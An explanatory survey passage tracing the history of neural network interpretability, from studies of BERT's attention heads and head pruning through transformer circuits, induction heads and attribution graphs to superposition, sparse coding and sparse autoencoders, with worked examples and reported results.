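In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a simple parser. They used newspaper text in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations. For each word, they recorded which other word a head attended to most, and counted how often this was the grammatically related word. In "She ate the apple", a head for direct objects should attend from "apple" to "ate". The test involves no training, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can.

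Some relations are easy to guess from word order, since an English article usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Their results, in percent:

| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
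| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but it can hardly explain a lead of more than 40 points. However, these heads did well only on particular relations, and no head did well on syntax as a whole. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of early research on BERT, reports the same conclusion from another study. Clark and colleagues also found a head that linked expressions such as "she" to the person they refer to. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two expressions and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

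To measure how much syntax the heads captured together, they trained a classifier that weighted the attention of all the heads according to the words involved. For 77% of words, it correctly identified the word they depend on grammatically. A network given only the word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%. The classifier reached only 30% when it used attention from a BERT with random weights above the word vectors. Most of the information about syntax therefore came from BERT's learned attention.

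In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply. In the head for direct objects, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients supported this idea. From layer 5 onwards, a small change in the attention to the separator barely affected BERT's output, so a large attention weight can evidently have very little effect.

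*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites the study by Clark and colleagues as a finding of mechanistic interpretability. Clark and colleagues called their own work "model analysis", so in this case at least, later readers applied the new name to old research.

### Which heads a model needs

A head may track direct objects without contributing much to the output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, looked in translation models for heads with recognisable roles, then tested which heads the models needed. Their main model translated English into Russian. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 heads.

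They found three roles for attention heads. Positional heads attended to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation clearly more accurately than a rule based on distance. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare one.

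To remove heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, which could close completely, and trained the encoder further with a penalty for open gates:

training loss = translation loss + λ · Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and λ sets the penalty for each one, so a larger λ leaves fewer heads. On a standard translation dataset, pruning the encoder from 48 heads to 10 lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, pruning it to 4 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25 points.

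Pruning tended to remove heads with recognisable roles last. When 17 heads remained, the encoder still had every role the researchers had identified. Removing heads is an intervention, so by 2019 an NLP study had already used a causal test to support its labels for heads. The evidence is stronger for the roles than for the particular heads, because the encoder kept training as heads were removed. Some roles moved to other heads during pruning, and positional heads began to track syntax too.

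The pruned heads may still have helped during training. Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same number of heads as the pruned ones, and these translated worse. With 26 heads each, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41. The full model, with 144 heads, scored 29.6.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model of attention. The model needed about one head for each hidden feature the data depended on, and could lose the others without much harm. Spare heads are therefore probably not specific to translation. As Clark and colleagues remarked, there may not be much to explain about a head that hardly affects the output.

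### The dispute over attention as explanation

Meanwhile, NLP researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Many LSTM classifiers at the time had a single attention layer, which gave every word in a text a weight and used those weights to average the hidden states. People often displayed the weights to explain a prediction. If a classifier labelled a film review positive and gave most weight to "brilliant", that word seemed to be the reason for the label.

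Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, rejected this practice. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction, which suggested that the original weights did not explain it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but not the argument from alternative weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Such weights are easy to find, because if "brilliant" and "moving" push a classifier equally towards "positive", moving all the attention from one to the other leaves the prediction unchanged. The average film review in the data had 179 tokens, which gave 179 weights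 to adjust and only one yes-or-no answer to preserve. Wiegreffe later co-wrote the paper that accuses mechanistic interpretability of repeating older work.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Forcing a model to weight all words equally lowered its F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. On sorting news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so that task could not settle the dispute.

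They then trained complete models to match the original models' predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible. They compared the two sets of weights by using each in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On one task, telling two kinds of anaemia apart, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

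Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, and mentions later work concluding that the answer depends heavily on the task. Clark and colleagues avoided the problem by separating what BERT had learned from what it used for a given task. They wanted to know what it had learned, so a head that tracked syntax interested them even if BERT did not always use it.

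Two Transformer heads with the same attention pattern can also have quite different effects, because the pattern does not show what information they copy or how later layers use it.

### Splitting a head in two

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, dealt with this by looking at a head's weights as well as its attention. They worked at Anthropic on Transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. A head computes its queries, keys, values and final update with four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Multiplying them in pairs gives two matrices that describe everything the head does:

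W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at positions i and j, the head computes

attention score of i for j = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

update at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention after softmax. The QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them. Software normally keeps the four matrices separate because this gives the same results much faster.

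With this notation, Elhage and colleagues could write a one-layer model's predictions as a sum of paths from the input to the output. Let tⱼ stand for the token at position j, W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the output matrix. Leaving out layer normalisation, the scores for the next token are

scores at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ

The term W_U W_E tᵢ is the direct path, which skips the heads. It can only represent which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head h. Once the attention shares are fixed, the formula is linear, so a researcher can examine each path separately and add up the results.

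A path through a head connects an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. One head, for example, raised the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and the score of "bay" after "keep … at". The formula also shows why this head had to make mistakes. Its QK matrix relates "keep" to "in" and "at", while its OV matrix separately relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay". A head that produces both correct phrases must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights, though they admit they picked some of the more interesting ones.

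This goes further than labelling a head by its attention, because the weights predict what the head will do, including where it will go wrong. But even the simplest model was too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. To summarise it, they looked for vectors v with

M v = λ v

where M is the expanded OV matrix. If λ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens in v raises the scores of that same combination, which is a sign of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, since a matrix with only positive values of λ can still lower the scores of some tokens that it reads.

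"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not claim that its general points are "necessarily novel", because other papers already contained many of them, at least implicitly. The formula is ordinary linear algebra. Its use in the paper was more original, since the earlier studies of heads by Clark and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues described attention patterns without deriving a model's predictions from its weights.

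### How two heads complete a pattern

A two-layer model has more paths. With 12 heads in each layer, it has 169: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head from each layer. Elhage and colleagues found that the 144 combined paths contributed little in small models. Heads in layer 1 had more effect by changing what the heads in layer 2 attended to.

This is how an induction head completes "A B … A" with "B". Suppose the text is "Zora Finch slept. Zora" and each word is a single token. A head in layer 1 attends from every token to the one before it and copies its identity, so that the stream at "Finch" now also contains the information "the previous token was Zora". The induction head, in layer 2, uses this information in its keys. Its query at the last "Zora" matches keys that contain "the previous token was Zora". If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, softmax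 gives these shares:

| Token | Previous token, copied by layer 1 | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zora | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| Finch | Zora | 4 | 0.93 |
| slept | Finch | 0 | 0.02 |
| . | slept | 0 | 0.02 |
| Zora | . | 0 | 0.02 |

The induction head's OV matrix then copies "Finch". If full attention to a token raises its score by 3, the score of "Finch" rises by 0.93 × 3, or about 2.8. The probability of "Finch" relative to a word that does not appear in the text therefore increases about 16-fold.

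An ordinary one-layer model can't do this. Its key at "Finch" depends only on "Finch" and its position, so no head can detect that "Zora" came before it. The method also works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can test this with repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

A study of attention patterns alone could have found a head that attends from "Zora" to "Finch", but not how the head located "Finch", because that depends on what another head wrote at that token's position. The circuit analysis goes further than the older catalogues of heads in this respect.

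### How far the evidence for induction heads goes

Olsson and colleagues made a much larger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They proposed that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured this ability by comparing losses, where a lower loss means better predictions:

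in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The score is negative if the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. In models with at least two layers, the score improved abruptly early in training, at about the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models had neither induction heads nor the sudden improvement.

The formation of induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models' design. They mixed each token's key with the previous token's key, which gave heads information they would otherwise have needed another layer to get. With this change, one-layer models also formed induction heads and showed the sudden improvement. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained small attention-only models, and removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context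 learning. This is strong causal evidence, but only for small models.

For large models, with up to about 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mainly correlational. Induction heads again formed as the score improved, and some heads that completed exact repetitions also did looser matching, such as attending to the corresponding word in a translation. This makes the proposal plausible, but something else that forms at the same time might account for much of the improvement. The score is also broader than what many people mean by in-context learning, which is learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

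*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, notes that the theory covers only attention heads, not feed-forward layers. The survey describes the theory as comprehensive for models with two attention layers and calls for further tests that remove components.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the most influential paper on heads from the newer community, cites the earlier NLP papers by Clark and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, along with another NLP study of whether BERT's heads track syntax.

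### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for a circuit in the small version of GPT-2, a model that people had used. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. A simple way to get the answer is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

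They found 26 attention heads, out of 144, that together carry out roughly this procedure:

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use this copy to mark "John" as repeated by a second route |
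| Inhibition | 4 | Carry the mark to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. From that result alone, someone could easily have concluded that the three name movers hardly mattered.

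Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by three criteria. Let F be the average lead of "Mary" over "John" in the scores for the next token, M the whole model and C the circuit alone. To remove a head, they replaced its activation with its average over similar sentences in which no name was repeated. A faithful circuit behaves like the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The lead was 3.56 in the whole model and the gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit reproduced about 87% of the lead. A circuit could do this and still miss important heads, such as the backups, which matter only when others fail. To test completeness, they removed the same set of heads K from the model and from the circuit and compared the results:

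|F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

This gap was small when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. When they searched for the worst case, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original lead, so the circuit was incomplete. They also tested minimality, which requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For every head, they found a set K such that removing the head along with K changed the circuit's performance beyond removing K alone, though for some heads the change was small.

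These criteria raised the standard of evidence. Voita and colleagues had shown that a model could do without most of its heads, but Wang and colleagues also asked whether the remaining heads fully explained one behaviour, and reported where their own explanation failed. That explanation covers only a few sentence patterns in one small model, and it leaves the feed-forward layers in place without explaining them.

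### Older explanations of whole computations

The automata that Giles and colleagues extracted in 1992 were complete algorithms, but Wang and colleagues could not claim that their circuit was complete. Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones by a simple rule, such as that a string must not contain three zeros in a row. An automaton for this rule needs four states: the string so far ends in no zeros, ends in one zero, ends in two zeros, or has been rejected.

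To find such an automaton in a trained network, they divided each neuron's range into a few intervals. With three neurons and two intervals each, every hidden state falls into one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes. They fed strings to the network, recorded which box the hidden state was in after each symbol, and treated the boxes as the automaton's states. A standard algorithm then merged states that behaved alike.

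Some of the extracted automata classified new strings better than the networks they came from. This suggests that they had captured the rule the networks were approximating, but it also means that they did not describe the networks exactly. By the criterion of faithfulness, they failed on any string that they classified correctly and the network did not. In 1996 Omlin and Giles showed that one network can yield several different automata that all fit the training examples, and suggested a way to choose among them. Current researchers have the same difficulty when more than one algorithm matches a network.

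Barez and colleagues compare recent work on circuits in language models to this research on automata. The aims are similar, but an automaton describes how a network moves between states without showing which neurons or weights produce a move, whereas Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads responsible for each step. The older networks were also tiny, and the researchers knew the rules of their tasks in advance.

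A closer precedent from NLP is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), in which Lakretz and colleagues studied how an LSTM with 1,300 units gets subject-verb agreement right across intervening words. They set one unit at a time to zero and found two that mattered far more than the others, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. They then examined the connections and found that the weights from these units to the output favoured verbs of the matching number. Another unit, whose activity followed the structure of the sentence from subject to verb, had strong connections to the gates that control when the number units store and keep information.

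Lakretz and colleagues had found a circuit in most respects. They identified its parts, tested them by intervention and used the weights to explain how they interact. They published a year before the first Circuits post, and complained that the field had "no mechanistic understanding" of agreement in LSTMs. NLP researchers had therefore already traced a language model's behaviour through connected components, though not through attention heads that read each other's output. Lakretz and colleagues also did not measure how much of the behaviour their units could reproduce alone, a test that Wang and colleagues later ran on their own circuit. In a current large model, a researcher is unlikely to find two neurons that handle a task almost by themselves.

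### Tracing features through a large model

Elhage and colleagues named their lack of progress on feed-forward layers as a major weakness. A transcoder helps by replacing such a layer with a sparse approximation:

feed-forward output ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b

Each feature i has an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most tokens, and a direction dᵢ that it adds to the residual stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature active in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Without this, the transcoder might need a separate copy of the feature in each layer.

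In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. These show which features influenced which others, and through them the next token, for one prompt. The method keeps the model's attention shares fixed at the values they had for that prompt, so that the effects of features on each other are linear. Elhage and colleagues had used the same trick in 2021. For one source feature and one target feature, the strength of the connection is

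attribution = Σₛ fₛ · Jₛ · g

Here fₛ is the vector the source feature writes at layer s, Jₛ describes how a change at that layer affects the target's layer, and g is the vector the target feature reads.

In a companion study, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". Like a swap in activation patching, this replacement tests a specific prediction about an intermediate step.

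The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model, replacing all the feed-forward layers with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only about half of cases. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstructions had an error of roughly a fifth by the standard measure. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adding the missing part as "error" nodes, which makes the graph reproduce the model's output exactly but leaves those nodes unexplained.

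Fixing the attention shares also limits the graph, which can show that a head moved information from "Finch" to the last "Zora" but not why it attended to "Finch". For an induction head, that is what most needs explaining. The newer tools can thus include the feed-forward layers partly because they leave out why heads attend where they do, which Elhage and colleagues had explained best.

### Tracing a probe's signal

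Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, combined the two traditions. They drew attribution graphs that end at the score of a linear probe instead of the next token, to find out which features produce the signal that the probe detects. Their probe direction is the difference between the average activation for positive examples, μ₊, and for negative ones, μ₋. The score is its dot product with the residual stream x:

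θ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

score = θ · x

For each prompt they compared the graph for the probe with an ordinary graph for the next token. Then they removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. They report these results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models, with the share of prompts whose next token changed in brackets:

| Model and property | Original score | Without features found only in the probe's graph | Without features found only in the next token's graph |
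|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

For toxicity, the results fit Palit and colleagues' conclusion that different features support the probe's score and the next token. The evidence for truthfulness is much weaker. Removing the features specific to the probe had no measurable effect in Llama, and in Gemma it changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Removing the features that the two graphs share in Gemma lowered the truthfulness score from 41.87 to 2.93 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a model's internal concepts and its output rely on circuits that do not overlap causally.

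They also predicted how accurate a probe would be from the shape of its graphs, such as how strongly a few features dominate. Across four properties and the layers of Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. They tested the predictions on combinations of property and layer left out of training, but the training data could still include neighbouring layers for the same property. Since graphs from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features from the early middle layers onwards, the test was easier than it looks. Leaving out a whole property would be a fairer test.

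The individual features are more informative about what the probes detect. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of sentences with the same topic, one toxic and one rewritten politely, so that it would pick up an intention to harm and not just keywords. But most of the signal came from two features in the first layer. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The polite versions leave such words out, so detecting them may be enough to tell the sentences apart. In the truthfulness data, which included false statements about where cities are, one of the most informative features responded to place names. A probe's accuracy could not have revealed either shortcut, and a control task with random labels would probably have missed them too.

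## From neurons and sparse word vectors to sparse autoencoders

Palit and colleagues could trace their toxicity probe to features for insults and slurs only because someone had already trained a transcoder to split the model's activations into features. Earlier researchers had hoped that each neuron already represented one property, which would have made such a tool unnecessary.

### The search for meaningful neurons

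Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016. They found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to represent these properties separately.

The best-known case is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI described in 2017. They trained an LSTM to predict the next character in a set of 82 million Amazon reviews. They also trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of the LSTM's 4,096 units. The classifier put most of its weight on a single unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used every unit. Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the model wrote new reviews made them mostly positive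 or mostly negative, respectively.

Two NLP papers from 2019, by largely the same group, made the search systematic. Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Bau and colleagues needed no labels. They trained several translation models separately and gave each neuron i in one model a score based on its most similar neuron j in another:

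score of neuron i = maxⱼ |correlation(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)|

If several networks independently develop a similar neuron, it is probably important for translation. Erasing the neurons with the highest scores damaged the translations far more than erasing those with the lowest. Bau and colleagues could also change the tense of some translations by setting the values of particular neurons, but they had less success with gender and number.

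This approach ran into trouble because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The Circuits researchers described an image classifier neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the problem is easy to miss in BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection of texts often shared an obvious pattern, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another collection shared a different one. Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite NLP researchers who doubted that anyone could explain a large model as the sum of its neurons.

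The sentiment neuron may have been an unusually easy case, because its network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment affects nearly every sentence. A model trained on all kinds of text has many more properties to represent, most of them rare.

### More features than dimensions

In 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular to each other. The features then interfere with each other, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time.

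Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: French text, legal language and sport. It could give them three directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle:

- French: (1, 0)
- legal language: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sport: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing negative results with zero:

| Active features | Activation | Reading for French | Reading for legal | Reading for sport |
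|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and legal | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One active feature comes through perfectly, two come through at half strength, and three cancel out. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, 99% of the tokens with any active feature have only one. If each is active on half of all tokens, that share drops to 43%. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the same dependence in small networks trained to compress artificial data. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rare, but kept only the most important ones when features were common.

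In the example, the first neuron is positive for French and negative for both other features, and the second is positive for legal language and negative for sport. Neither neuron stands for one feature, so superposition would explain why the search for meaningful neurons stalled. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer uses superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, while superposition is a property of a whole layer. It adds that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights. The invented vectors for "keys" and "dog" in the first section also mixed two properties in both neurons, although two neurons were enough to represent two properties without superposition.

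NLP researchers had already proposed something similar for word vectors. In 2018 Arora and colleagues argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, among them the garment and the drawn match. They called this "linear superposition" and recovered the senses by describing each word's vector with a few directions from a learned set of about 2,000. The later experiments on small networks used the same term and added an account of when training produces superposition.

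### Sparse codes for images, words and BERT

The method Arora and colleagues used is called sparse coding, and it came from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns from which they could build small patches of natural images. They described each patch x as a weighted sum of patterns dᵢ with weights aᵢ, and chose patterns and weights to make this quantity small:

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

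The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises nonzero weights, for example with S(a) = |a|, so that each patch is rebuilt from only a few patterns. The learned patterns were mostly short edges at particular places and angles, much like those that some cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Subramanian and colleagues brought a neural network version of this to word vectors in a method called SPINE, published in 2018. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and then tries to rebuild the input from it. SPINE's autoencoder converted ordinary word vectors into vectors of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Besides the error, its training penalised any dimension that was active too often, and it added this penalty for every number h in the new vectors:

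h(1 − h)

The penalty is zero when h is 0 or 1 and largest when h is 0.5, so it pushed the values towards 0 or 1. To test the result, the researchers showed people several words with high values on one dimension and one word with a low value, and asked which did not belong. People found the odd word much more often with SPINE's dimensions than with those of the original vectors.

In 2021 Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied sparse coding to BERT's activations, making Olshausen one of the first people to apply his own method to a Transformer. They learned a single set of directions for all of BERT's layers and described each direction by reading the texts that activated it most. Some directions separated the senses of a word, while others responded to sentence patterns or to links between distant parts of a text. The paper, which appeared at an NLP workshop, described an activation as a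 "linear superposition" of such factors more than a year before the Anthropic study of small networks.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations h, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

The function f is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, and b_D is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over many activations:

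loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The last term is λ times the sum of the feature activations. The whole expression is the 1996 objective with a particular penalty. The practical difference is that ordinary sparse coding has to search for the best weights for each new input, while an SAE's encoder estimates them with one matrix multiplication. SPINE had an encoder too, so the mechanistic interpretability community did not invent this.

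The encoder's estimate can be worse than the result of a search. The activation for French and legal language together is (0.5, 0.87). If the rows of W_E and the columns of W_D are the three directions from the example, and the offsets are zero, the encoder gives both active features 0.5. The decoder then produces (0.25, 0.43), with a squared error of 0.25. A search could find the correct weights, 1 and 1, which rebuild the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.35 for the SAE and 0.2 for the search. Training would adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, but one simple formula cannot suit every combination of features.

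The penalty can also distort the features themselves. Suppose a model represents "short" by two perpendicular directions, one for the word itself and one for words that start with "s", both with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. The SAE's training loss is therefore lower if the feature for initial "s" is inactive on "short". Because of this problem, known as feature absorption, a feature with an obvious description can have arbitrary exceptions.

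Newer versions control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the others to zero, an idea that Makhzani and Frey published in 2013. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge showed in a December 2022 forum post that SAEs could recover known features from artificial data. Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023, as did Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic group studied a one-layer Transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 in detail, finding features for DNA sequences and legal language. One of the researchers rated samples of features and neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features much easier to interpret.

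In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers also compared the features with the model's neurons. For 82% of the features, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the older search for individual neurons would have missed most of these features.

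The dictionaries were still far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

| Work | Input | How it gets a sparse code | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field (1996) | Image patches | Search for each patch | About 200 patterns | Explain cells in the visual cortex |
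| SPINE (2018) | Word vectors | Encoder | 1,000 dimensions | Make word vectors readable |
| Yun and colleagues (2021) | BERT's activations | Search for each activation | One dictionary for 12 layers | See what each layer represents |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Feed-forward activations | Encoder | 4,096 features in the main dictionary | Replace polysemantic neurons as the unit of analysis |
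| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Residual stream of a commercial model | Encoder | Up to 34 million features | Find features relevant to safety |

The objective changed least, since every version trades reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. The input had already changed from images to word vectors to Transformer activations before the mechanistic interpretability community took up the method. That community mostly changed the method's scale and purpose. With thousands of times more features, researchers could look for specific things such as a bridge or a bug in a program, and they hoped to explain a whole model using the features as its basic parts. Barez and colleagues say that SAEs build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning.

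### Detecting a known concept

If SAE features are the model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on probing, the oldest task in the field. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google that already had SAEs.

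An SAE probe works on the feature activations instead of the original ones. For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two labels and trained a linear classifier on them. They hoped a classifier with a few meaningful inputs would be less likely to overfit, which means learning chance patterns in its training examples. Their baselines were an ordinary linear probe and four other standard classifiers, all using the original activations.

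With dozens of SAE probes to choose from, one of them may beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data and only then looks at the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added to the choice:

benefit of SAEs = test score when SAE probes are available − test score when they are not

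With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. SAEs should have helped when examples were few or a label was rare, but they gave no average benefit even with as few as two examples or with labels split as unevenly as 95 to 5. Mislabelled validation data can't be used to pick a method, so the test with wrong labels compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe, and the SAE probe did no better.

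SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature had a clear meaning, but a narrower one than its description suggested. It responded to the phrase "living room" and identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic method on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But taking the maximum works badly for ordinary activations, so the Anthropic study had compared SAEs with a weak baseline. After Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to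 attend to, SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their study, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

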